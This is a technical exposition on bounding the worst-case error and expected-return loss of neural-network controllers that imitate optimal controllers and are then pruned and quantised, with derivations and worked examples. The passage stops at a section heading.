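# Worst-case error bounds for compressed and quantised neural controllers

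## Neural controllers, their specifications and the sources of error

A neural controller is a neural network that maps the measured state of a system, such as the speed of a motor or the position of an aircraft, to the action applied to that system. Engineers usually train it to imitate a better controller that is too large or too slow for the device, either a table of decisions worked out in advance or an optimisation that the device would have to solve at every time step. They often then compress the network by deleting some of its weights and storing the rest in a few bits each. Both imitation and compression change the actions somewhat. A worst-case error bound is a number that this change cannot exceed at any state in a given set. Engineers want such a bound because a controller that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong at a few states.

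A simple example is the controller for an impact wrench, a tool that drives bolts with up to 40 hammer blows a second. A badly aligned blow loses energy and wears the parts, and a hammer that rebounds too far sends harmful vibration into the operator's hands. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) modelled the mechanism, with limits on the hammer's travel and the motor's torque, and used optimisation to choose the torque. The tool needs a new torque every millisecond, but the optimisation took 115.9 milliseconds on average, even on a desktop processor. So they solved it in advance for 1.5 million sampled situations and trained a network of five layers, with 50 neurons each, to reproduce the answers. The network takes six numbers (the angles and speeds of hammer and spindle, the target angle and the last torque)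 and returns the next torque in 0.24 milliseconds on average. Its slowest evaluation on the same processor took 1.64 milliseconds, which is over the limit, though the controller ran at the full rate on the test rig's microcontroller.

The specification consists of the model, the limits and the objective. Solving the optimisation gives the optimal controller under that specification, and the network approximates this controller.

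### Memory, speed and power

The obstacle for the wrench was speed, but for other systems it is memory. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, studied two masses joined by springs, with four state variables. The exact control law divides the state space into 2,317 regions, each with its own linear formula, and takes 691.9 kB to store. A network of six hidden layers with six neurons each has 247 weights and biases and takes 1.93 kB. It brought the masses to rest only 1.5% more slowly on average than the exact law, and a low-cost microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory evaluated it in 1.6 milliseconds. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the prediction and the number of constraints, so for larger systems the exact law soon becomes impractical even to compute. Memory is also a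 problem for controllers stored as tables, such as ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose table takes up gigabytes.

Small networks also draw little power. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*) put forty controllers for a balancing pole and a quadrotor on a 128 MHz microcontroller. The controllers needed 0.5 to 7.5 kB of storage, 10 to 259 microseconds per decision, and at most 3.67 microjoules. Kresse and Lampert (2025, *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*) designed heavily quantised controllers for a low-end programmable chip, with latencies from 0.2 to 243 microseconds.

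### Two ways to write the specification

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the system is in some state $s$, the controller chooses an action $a$, and the system moves at random to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The controller collects a reward $R(s,a)$ on the way. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state, so a neural controller is a policy. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function of a policy is its expected return from each starting state:

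$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,\pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The expectation averages over the random transitions. The highest value that any policy can reach from $s$ is the optimal expected return $V^*(s)$. It helps to have a second function, the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after:

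$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Dynamic programming finds $Q^*$ by starting from a guess and applying these equations repeatedly to every state and action until the values converge. The result is a table, and the optimal controller looks up the current state and takes the action with the highest value. When a network replaces the table, its outputs are approximate action values, and an error in them does harm only if it changes which action has the highest value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bounded the loss in expected return that such errors can cause. This loss, $V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is the value loss of the controller in use.

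Model predictive control (MPC) starts from a model of the system's motion, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k)$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the control input. At each time step the controller measures the current state $x$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_j,u_j) + \ell_f(x_N)$$

subject to $x_0 = x$, the model, and the constraints $x_j \in \mathcal{X}$, $u_j \in \mathcal{U}$ and $x_N \in \mathcal{X}_f$. The stage cost $\ell$ penalises, say, distance from a target and use of energy. The terminal cost $\ell_f$ and the terminal set $\mathcal{X}_f$ stand in for everything beyond the horizon $N$. The controller applies only the first input of the solution, then measures again and repeats. This defines a function from states to inputs, the MPC feedback law $\kappa(x) = u_0^*$, and it is this function that the network has to imitate. If the model is linear, the cost quadratic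 and the constraints linear, the law is piecewise affine: a patchwork of linear formulas with offsets, like the one with 2,317 regions.

The MPC problem above has no randomness, and it minimises a cost where an MDP maximises a reward. Its constraints are separate from the objective. A plain MDP accounts for safety only to the extent that the reward penalises danger, so Cao and colleagues add separate constraint functions to theirs. In MPC, "optimal" means optimal for the modelled problem over $N$ steps, not over the life of the machine.

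### ReLU networks, pruning and quantisation

A feed-forward network passes its input $z^{(0)}$ through a series of layers. Layer $l$ multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function:

$$z^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} z^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right).$$

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network applies $\sigma(v) = \max(0,v)$ in every layer except the last, which has no activation. Each hidden neuron either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero. The network is therefore affine for any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, and piecewise affine overall, like the explicit law of linear MPC. Karg and Lucia proved that ReLU networks can represent such a law exactly, using for each control input the difference of two deep networks whose hidden layers each have one more neuron than there are state variables. In practice,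 training minimises the average squared error at sampled states and leaves some error, so it does not produce this exact network.

Pruning compresses a trained network by setting some of its weights to zero. Kresse and Lampert cite several works in which policies lost more than 95% of their weights without losing return. They did not prune their own networks, because zeros scattered through a matrix are hard for hardware to exploit. Even a smaller reduction can fail, as in *Enhancing Field-Oriented Control of Electric Drives with Tiny Neural Network* (2025), where an automatic search over network designs cut the number of parameters by up to 75.7% but the smaller network did not control the motor satisfactorily. The researchers instead pruned the 1,400-parameter version and then stored its 32-bit numbers as 8-bit integers.

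That last step is quantisation. In the notation of Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, lightly adapted, uniform quantisation turns a real number $v$ into an integer and back again:

$$v_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}(v/\Delta) + z;\; C_{\text{lb}}, C_{\text{ub}}\right), \qquad \hat v = \Delta\,(v_{\text{int}} - z).$$

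Here $\Delta$ is the scale, the distance between neighbouring representable values, and $z$ is an offset, often zero. Clamping replaces any integer outside the limits $C_{\text{lb}}$ and $C_{\text{ub}}$ with the nearer limit. For signed four-bit integers, the limits are −8 and 7. If $\Delta = 0.1$ and $z = 0$, a weight of 0.437 is divided by $\Delta$ to give 4.37, which rounds to 4, so the device works with 0.4 and the error is 0.037. Rounding alone causes an error of at most half a step, here 0.05. Clamping can cause a much larger error. A weight of 0.93 becomes 9.3, rounds to 9, is clamped to 7 and is converted back to 0.7, an error of 0.23. Kresse and Lampert avoid most of the clamping error by tying each matrix's scale to its largest weight, which keeps the error of every weight within one step.

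A fully quantised network rounds its weights and also rounds and clamps the outputs of each hidden layer, and the resulting errors pass through all later layers. One can quantise a network after training, or train it with the rounding in place so that the weights adapt to it. Kresse and Lampert trained with rounding on five simulated walking and running tasks. Using two or three bits per weight, they matched the returns of full-precision controllers, even though two bits allow each weight only four values. The inputs were more sensitive to rounding, and one task needed eight bits for them.

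### The error of training and the error of compression

Three controllers are now in play. Write $\kappa(x)$ for the output of the optimal controller at state $x$, $N(x)$ for that of the trained network in full precision, and $\hat N(x)$ for that of the pruned and quantised network on the device. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third:

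$$\|\kappa(x) - \hat N(x)\| \;\le\; \|\kappa(x) - N(x)\| + \|N(x) - \hat N(x)\|.$$

Because this holds at every state, the worst-case output error of the deployed controller is at most the worst-case training error plus the worst-case compression error, provided that both are measured over the same set of states and in the same norm. For example, if the trained network's output is always within 0.010 newton-metres of the wrench's optimal torque, and compression never changes that output by more than 0.004 newton-metres, the device's error never exceeds 0.014 newton-metres. The true worst-case error may well be smaller, because the two errors can partly cancel and their maxima may occur at different states.

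The split is useful because the two errors are bounded differently. Bounding the compression error requires only the two networks, not the specification. Debbas and colleagues accordingly define quantisation error as the deviation between original and quantised outputs over a region of inputs. Bounding the training error requires comparing the network with the solution of an optimisation, or with a table, at every state. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, write this error as $e(x) = \kappa(x) - \kappa_{\text{NN}}(x)$ and require $\|e(x)\| \le \epsilon$ for all $x$ in the permitted set. In machine learning, "training error" usually means the average error on the training examples, which is a much weaker measure. In *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026), a network trained on 100,000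 samples of a small linear MPC law had a mean squared error of about 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.025. Its worst-case error was about 0.40, sixteen times as large.

Designers who train with rounding from the start may have no full-precision network worth comparing with, in which case they have to compare the deployed network directly with the optimum. Cao and colleagues observe that compressing a controller voids the statistical guarantees established for the original, so they search for tiny networks and verify those. Anyone who already has a large verified controller and wants to keep what is known about it can instead bound the compression error.

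Neither term of the sum includes error from a faulty specification. On the real wrench, the network settled at a spring angle of about 0.16 radians instead of the target 0.2, which Benazet and colleagues attributed to a probable mismatch between the model and the machine. A perfect copy of the optimal controller would presumably have shown much the same offset.

### Outputs, returns and trajectories

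The errors discussed so far are differences between outputs at a single state. A bound can also limit the loss in expected return (the value loss), or cover the safety of whole trajectories by limiting where the system can go or how likely it is to break a constraint. Engineers mostly care about the return and the trajectories, but output errors are the easiest to compute, and deriving the other bounds from them takes further argument. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, note that small approximation errors alone do not generally guarantee that a controller respects its constraints or keeps the system stable. At the edge of the permitted region, a slightly wrong action can be enough to take the system outside it. In closed loop, each action also affects the next state, so small errors can carry the system to states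 that the optimal controller would never have visited.

Good returns do not show that a controller is safe either. The network that Karg and Lucia trained for the two masses had an average settling time only 1.5% longer than the exact controller's, but it kept within all limits from only 97.7% as many starting states. For a pendulum on a cart the figure was 95.1%. Such failures barely affect the average settling time. Kresse and Lampert judge their two-bit controllers by reward alone, but say that a real system would need safety considered as well.

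In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) pose the worst-case output error as one optimisation over a single state. They pose the set of states reachable after several steps as another, in which the network appears once per step. Some checks fall between these two. Benazet and colleagues simulated 35,000 trajectories, and in about 98% of them the network stayed within 2% of the optimal controller at every step. This is a statistical result about outputs along trajectories, and it does not establish what happens to the hammer in the remaining trajectories.

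In a worst-case bound on expected return, the expectation averages over the system's randomness, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise, from a given starting state. The worst case is the starting state for which that average is least favourable. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* write the quantity as $\|V^{\hat\pi} - V^*\|_\infty$, the largest difference over all states between two functions whose values are already averages. If the value loss is 1 from one state and 5 from another, the worst case is 5, however the individual runs turn out.

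Such a bound therefore gives no guarantee about a single unlucky run. Suppose a crash reduces the reward by 1,000 units, there is no discounting, and the two controllers are otherwise equal. A value loss of at most 0.1 still allows one extra crash in 10,000 runs. A designer who cannot accept that risk can write a specification that judges each action by its worst possible outcome. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis of value loss to such minimax problems.

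## From errors in the network's outputs to loss of expected return

The return a controller loses depends on how often its errors change an action and how much each changed action reduces the reward over the rest of the run. A worst-case output error ε limits both, but the limit is useful only if ε is small compared with the reward available in a single step. The argument differs between networks that output a value for each state or action and networks that output the action itself.

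### The bound for approximate values

Suppose a network holds an approximation $\hat V$ that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value function $V^*$ at every state. The device uses it by looking one step ahead: in state $s$ it takes the action that maximises $R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\hat V(s')$. This rule is the greedy policy for $\hat V$, written $\hat\pi$ below. For finitely many states and actions, Singh and Yee proved that

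$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every } s,$$

which improves by a factor of $\gamma$ on a result in Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 textbook on dynamic programming.

Write $L(s)$ for the value loss on the left, and let $z$ be a state where it is largest. Let $a$ be an optimal action at $z$ and $b$ the greedy one. Since the greedy policy takes $b$, that action must look at least as good as $a$ when judged by $\hat V$:

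$$R(z,a) + \gamma\sum_{y} P(y \mid z,a)\hat V(y) \;\le\; R(z,b) + \gamma\sum_{y} P(y \mid z,b)\hat V(y).$$

Now replace $\hat V$ by $V^*$ on both sides. Each side changes by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, because the values enter only through a discounted average. The two sides then become $Q^*(z,a)$ and $Q^*(z,b)$, so

$$Q^*(z,a) - Q^*(z,b) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon.$$

This is the cost of taking the wrong action once and acting optimally afterwards. The greedy policy may go on making mistakes, so split its loss at $z$ into the cost of this step and the cost of later ones:

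$$L(z) = \big[Q^*(z,a) - Q^*(z,b)\big] + \big[Q^*(z,b) - V^{\hat\pi}(z)\big].$$

Both terms in the last bracket start with action $b$ and differ only in what follows, so the bracket equals $\gamma\sum_y P(y \mid z,b)L(y)$. No state has a larger loss than $z$, so the bracket is at most $\gamma L(z)$. Therefore $L(z) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L(z)$, and solving for $L(z)$ gives the bound.

For a network that replaces a table of action values, $b$ is simply the action with the highest output. If $\hat Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$ for every state and action, then $\hat Q(z,a) \le \hat Q(z,b)$ implies $Q^*(z,a) - \varepsilon \le Q^*(z,b) + \varepsilon$. One mistake now costs up to $2\varepsilon$, the rest of the proof is unchanged, and the bound becomes

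$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor of $\gamma$ disappears because the error now affects the choice directly instead of through the discounted value of the next state. The advantage is that the device needs no model of rewards and transitions. If a device does look ahead, an error of up to $\alpha$ in its reward function adds $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ to the loss. The lookahead may also be inexact, for instance because of rounding. If the chosen action's lookahead value is up to $\eta$ below the best, the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give an extra term of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$.

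With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns lie between 0 and 100. If every action value is within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of its optimal value, the controller loses at most $2 \times 0.01/0.01 = 2$. An error of 1 is only 1% of the range of returns, but it gives a bound of 200, twice the largest possible loss. For any discount factor, the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, half the largest single-step reward. As a share of the range of returns, this threshold falls from 5% at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 0.5% at 0.99 and 0.05% at 0.999. A network whose errors look small relative to the full range of values may therefore have no guarantee.

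The bound depends on the sum of the training error and the compression error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, every 0.001 that compression adds to the worst-case error of the action values adds at most 0.2 to the possible loss of expected return.

### When the optimal values are unknown

To find $\varepsilon$ one has to know $V^*$ or $Q^*$. A table from dynamic programming comes close. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, repeated application of the optimality equation shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$ per sweep. Starting from zero with $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards in $[0,1]$, 917 sweeps bring every entry within 0.01 of the truth. Without such a table, one can check instead how nearly the network satisfies the equation itself. Write

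$$(T\hat V)(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\hat V(s')\Big], \qquad \delta = \max_s \big|(T\hat V)(s) - \hat V(s)\big|.$$

The number $\delta$ is the largest Bellman residual. Computing it takes the model and the network but not the optimal values. Since $V^* = TV^*$, and $T$ brings any two functions closer together by a factor of at least $\gamma$,

$$\|V^* - \hat V\|_\infty \le \|TV^* - T\hat V\|_\infty + \|T\hat V - \hat V\|_\infty \le \gamma\|V^* - \hat V\|_\infty + \delta,$$

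and therefore $\varepsilon \le \delta/(1-\gamma)$. Singh and Yee credit this step to Porteus. Putting it into their theorem gives a loss of at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, the form in which the lecture notes state it.

The squared denominator makes this version very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ it allows a loss of 198. Williams and Baird (1994), in *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*, worked on sharper results for greedy policies, and a much better bound takes only one more step. The greedy policy's own value function satisfies an equation like the optimal one, with the greedy action in place of the maximum. At $\hat V$ the two equations agree, because the greedy action is by definition the maximising one, so $\hat V$ fails both by the same residual. The argument above then places $\hat V$ within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^{\hat\pi}$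 as well as of $V^*$, and the two functions can differ by at most

$$\|V^* - V^{\hat\pi}\|_\infty \le \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, this is 2 instead of 198. The same bound holds for a network that outputs action values, with the residual taken over all states and actions.

A network whose action values are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has a residual of at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, so the residual bound is at most twice the bound we would get from knowing $\varepsilon$ exactly. Not knowing the optimal values therefore matters less than one might expect from the squared denominator. Finding the maximum residual is harder, because the residual has to be small at every state, including states that no training example covers, and each evaluation needs an average over all possible next states.

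### The gap between the best two actions

How large an error in the action values must be before it changes the decision depends on the state. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the action gap, the difference between $Q^*$ for the best action $a^*$ at $s$ and $Q^*$ for the second-best. If $\varepsilon < \Delta(s)/2$, then for any other action $a$

$$\hat Q(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \ge Q^*(s,a) + \Delta(s) - \varepsilon > Q^*(s,a) + \varepsilon \ge \hat Q(s,a),$$

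and the network takes the optimal action. With optimal values of 62.40 and 62.37, for instance, the gap is 0.03. An error of 0.01 cannot change the decision, while an error of 0.02 can.

The condition can also be applied to the gap between the network's own outputs, which is more convenient in practice because those outputs are available and $Q^*$ may not be. If the network's highest output exceeds its second-highest by more than $2\varepsilon$, the action it selects is optimal. The same argument applies to compression, with the trained network in place of $Q^*$. The compressed network takes the same action as the original wherever the original's top two outputs differ by more than twice the compression error. If that holds at every state, the two controllers behave identically even if their outputs differ.

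It rarely holds at every state. If the values vary continuously, the gap reaches zero wherever the best action changes from one region of the state space to the next. Gaps also tend to be small in controllers that decide many times a second, because one wrong decision can be corrected a moment later. It is therefore more useful to ask how much time the system spends in states with small gaps.

### Controllers that output actions

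The controller of a motor or a quadrotor usually outputs a torque or a thrust, so its error is a distance between actions. Turning this distance into a loss of return takes an identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, the performance difference lemma. Two definitions come first. The advantage $A^{\pi'}(s,a) = Q^{\pi'}(s,a) - V^{\pi'}(s)$ is what one gains by taking action $a$ once before following policy $\pi'$. The distribution $d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ is the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in $s$ after starting from $s_0$. For any two policies,

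$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\pi'}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{s_0}}\big[A^{\pi'}(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

To prove the lemma, we run $\pi$ from $s_0$ and add up $\gamma^t\big[R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^{\pi'}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi'}(s_t)\big]$ over all steps. The value terms from consecutive steps cancel, leaving only $-V^{\pi'}(s_0)$, so the sum is the return of the run minus $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$. On average, the bracket at step $t$ equals the advantage of the action $\pi$ takes there. Taking expectations gives the lemma.

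Now let $\pi$ be the deployed controller $\hat\pi$ and $\pi'$ the optimal one. With the sign reversed, the lemma becomes an exact formula for the value loss:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\hat\pi}_{s_0}}\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\hat\pi(s))\big].$$

For a network of action values, the bracket is at most $2\varepsilon$, which gives the Singh–Yee bound again. The bracket is zero in states where the gap exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so the bound can be multiplied by the fraction of discounted time the controller spends in the other states. If the controller with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ spends at most 3% of its discounted time in states with gaps of 0.02 or less, its loss is at most 0.06 instead of 2.

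For a network of actions, suppose that $Q^*$ is Lipschitz in the action with constant $L_Q$, so that changing the action by some distance changes the expected return by at most $L_Q$ times that distance. If the network's action is always within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal one, the bracket is at most $L_Q\varepsilon$ and

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \le \frac{L_Q\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If a torque error at a single step reduces return by at most 5 units per newton-metre, an error of up to 0.004 newton-metres at every step reduces expected return by at most 2 units when $\gamma = 0.99$. The true loss is often much smaller. Where $Q^*$ is smooth and the optimal action lies strictly inside the permitted range, $Q^*$ is flat at its maximum, so for small errors the loss per step is roughly proportional to the square of the error. If the optimal action is at a torque limit, $Q^*$ may not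 be flat there, and the loss per step can be proportional to the error itself.

The difficulty is to find a finite $L_Q$. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, treated the imitation of an expert and applied the lemma the other way round, averaging over the states that the expert visits and using the imitator's own action-value function. That average has the advantage that one can estimate it from the expert's demonstrations. The constant they need comes from earlier work by Rachelson and Lagoudakis:

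$$L_Q = \frac{L_r}{1 - \gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)}, \qquad \text{provided that } \gamma L_p(1+L_\pi) < 1.$$

Here $L_r$, $L_p$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the transitions and the policy. $L_p$ measures how far apart two nearby states can move in one step, and $L_\pi$ measures how strongly the controller reacts to a change of state. (For $Q^*$ the factor containing $L_\pi$ drops out, since taking the best action at each state cannot make the values vary faster.) Maran and colleagues say that the condition is often unrealistic. Discount factors are usually close to 1, $L_p < 1$ would mean that all states converge under the same actions, and a controller with $L_\pi$ near zero hardly controls the system. In the formula, every reaction of the controller also adds to the divergence, even when the reaction stabilises the system.

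Maran and colleagues show with a small example that the value function's slope can be infinite when the condition fails. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and each step multiplies it by 1.15 and clips the result to that interval. The reward equals the state. At $\gamma = 0.75$ the value function's steepest slope is 7.27, exactly the value given by the formula. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the product $\gamma L_p$ is 1.035, so differences between states grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and the slope at zero is infinite. They also prove that for some systems with Lipschitz rewards, transitions and policies, no finite constant relates the loss to the average action error.

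In general, only a weaker bound holds, proportional to $\varepsilon^\alpha$ for any exponent $\alpha$ below both 1 and $-\log\gamma/\log(L_p(1+L_\pi))$. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit on $\alpha$ is about 0.75, so the bound still falls reasonably fast as the error shrinks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_p(1+L_\pi) = 2$, which is not extreme for a feedback controller, the limit is 0.0145. Making the network a thousand times more accurate then lowers the bound by less than 10%.

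Maran and colleagues restore a bound proportional to the action error by adding random noise to the actions of both controllers, which smooths the value function without any assumption about the system. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each component, the largest absolute action value divided by $\sigma$ replaces $L_Q$. In their simulations of a pendulum, a lunar lander and a walking robot, at least seven of nine trained controllers had no significant drop in return even under heavy noise. But the constant is large. With action values up to 100, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an action error of 0.001 gives a bound of 100, which is as large as the largest action value. The method would also be hard to use on a machine whose specification requires smooth torque.

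If the system is unstable and the discount factor is close to 1, a small action error gives no useful bound on return without further knowledge of the closed loop, for example from the stability arguments of control theory.

### Tightness and the states actually visited

The notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe the bound for approximate values as probably loose. It is loose for most systems, but no smaller constant would hold for all of them. In a system with one state, two actions with rewards 0.02 and 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal action values are 2.00 and 1.98. A network with an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ may output 1.99 for both, and if it always breaks the tie in favour of the second action, it earns nothing. The loss is then 2, exactly $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It is this large only if the network makes the worst possible mistake at every step.

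*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives a less artificial example of this. State aggregation is a crude form of compression that sorts the states into groups and stores one value per group. In the example, which minimises costs, the controller can move to a state with zero cost or stay where it is and incur a cost at every step. The zero-cost state shares its group with many states that cost 2 to leave, and the current state shares its group with many whose cost is −2. The system almost never visits these other states, but the usual fitting procedure gives each the same weight as the two that matter. Some assignment of one value per group lies within 1 of the optimum everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the procedure arrives at values near 200 and −200, so the controller will accept any cost up to about 396 per step to avoid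 the zero-cost state.

Weighting each state by how often the resulting controller visits it removes the problem. Van Roy proved that the loss per step, averaged over the visited states, is then at most $2\gamma$ times the smallest achievable approximation error, or 1.98 in the example. This improves on the general bound by a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$, here 200. However, the weights and the controller depend on each other, so a solution may not exist, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one. His analysis also assumes that the system can get from any state to any other. This is false for irreversible failures such as an aircraft crash, where a good average over visited states is little guide to the return from a particular starting state.

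The exact formula for a finished controller's value loss weights the error in each state by the time the controller spends there. When engineers average errors over a different set of states, the weights can be wrong. If the controller spends 1% of its discounted time in a region that supplied only 0.01% of the test samples, an error there counts a hundred times as much in the return as in the test average. Kakade and Langford derive a factor of this kind for their learning algorithm, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often the learned policy does. The choice of average also matters. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that the mean absolute error of predicted values controls the loss better than the usual mean squared error. A worst-case ε avoids the mismatch because it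 holds under every weighting of the states, but it also counts errors in states the controller may never reach.

### Expected and worst outcomes

All these bounds concern expected returns. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the expectation is often the wrong criterion and gave algorithms that minimise the worst-case total discounted cost instead. His later paper, *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, also shows how tasks with this minimax criterion relate to expectation-based ones.

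The Singh–Yee proof carries over to minimax tasks with one change. The average over next states gives way to the least favourable next state that can occur:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \,:\, P(s' \mid s,a) > 0} V^*(s').$$

The same proof holds for the worst case, because shifting every value by at most $\varepsilon$ shifts the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$, just as it does the average. If a greedy controller's values are within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum, the return it guarantees in its worst run is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below what the optimal controller can guarantee. This bound is no weaker than the one for expected return, and it covers individual runs. However, the network must approximate the minimax values, because a small error relative to the ordinary expected values does not bound the loss in the worst run.

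*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the minimax criterion as typically too restrictive. If a strong enough gust can bring down an aircraft whatever the controller does, the worst outcome of every action is a crash, however unlikely, and the minimax values may hardly distinguish a careful action from a reckless one. The designer therefore has to exclude some outcomes from the model, and the guarantee holds only if those outcomes do not occur.

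### Small losses that amount to failure

Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted return need not mean that a controller nearly succeeds. Their example is a task whose only objective is to reach a goal. Suppose arrival earns a reward of 1 and nothing else is rewarded. An optimal controller that needs $d$ steps has a return of $\gamma^d$, and a controller that never arrives has a return of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a goal 500 steps away, the difference is 0.0066. A controller could therefore fail from every start 459 or more steps from the goal and still have a correct certificate that its value loss is at most 0.01 everywhere.

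Raising the discount factor gives distant failures more weight in the return, but it weakens the bound. At $\gamma = 0.999$, arriving from 500 steps away is worth 0.61, so a policy that never arrives now loses far more than 0.01. But for the same error in the action values, the bound on the loss is ten times as large. Singh and Yee advise choosing the rewards and discount factors carefully, so that small numerical errors do not produce policies that fail the real objective. For the bound to rule out such failures, the loss it permits must be smaller than the difference in return between success and failure from every start that matters.

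Averages over starting states can also hide failures. Maran and colleagues, like Kakade and Langford, measure performance as an average over a distribution of starts. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely starting states, and the optimal controller earns 100 from each. A compressed controller matches it from 9,990 of them but always fails from the other ten, earning 0. Its average loss is 0.1, or 0.1% of the optimal return. A controller that loses 0.1 from every start has the same average loss and may be perfectly acceptable. The worst-case value loss is 100 for the first controller and 0.1 for the second, so even a loose bound of 2 that holds at every state would rule out the first. Testing might not rule it out, because 1,000 runs from randomly chosen starts would miss all ten bad states about 37% of the time.

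## Bounding the difference between a network and its compressed version

Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 0.73, but the device can store only multiples of one eighth, so it uses 0.75 instead. For an input between 0 and 1, this changes the product by at most 0.02. The device also rounds the neuron's output to the nearest eighth, which moves it by at most half a step, or 0.0625. The compressed neuron's output is therefore within 0.02 + 0.0625 = 0.0825 of the original output. This bound is nearly tight. For an input just above 0.9167, the device computes a little over 0.6875 and rounds up to 0.75, while the original neuron gives 0.669, an error of 0.081.

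Now let this output feed a second neuron, whose weight of 1.4 the device stores as 1.375. If $y$ is the original output of the first neuron and $\hat y$ the compressed one, the two products differ by

$$1.375\,\hat y - 1.4\,y = 1.375\,(\hat y - y) + (1.375 - 1.4)\,y.$$

The inherited error contributes at most 1.375 × 0.0825 = 0.113, and the new weight error at most 0.025 × 0.73 = 0.018. The total is 0.132, or 0.194 if the device rounds the second output as well. The same calculation works for a whole layer. If the vector $e^{(l)}$ holds one error bound per neuron, then

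$$e^{(l)} \le |\hat W^{(l)}|\, e^{(l-1)} + |\hat W^{(l)} - W^{(l)}|\,|z^{(l-1)}| + |\hat b^{(l)} - b^{(l)}| + \xi,$$

where the absolute values apply to each entry and $\xi$ is half a rounding step. A ReLU adds nothing, because it never moves two numbers further apart. Clamping adds an error only where an output exceeds the largest number the device can represent.

The factor $|\hat W^{(l)}|$ can make the bound very loose. If each neuron has 50 inputs with weights of size 0.2, a layer can multiply the error by 10, and five such layers can multiply it by 100,000. Growth that large would require every error to have the worst possible sign at every neuron at once. Real errors partly cancel, so a useful method has to account for some of the cancellation.

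### Subtracting the output ranges

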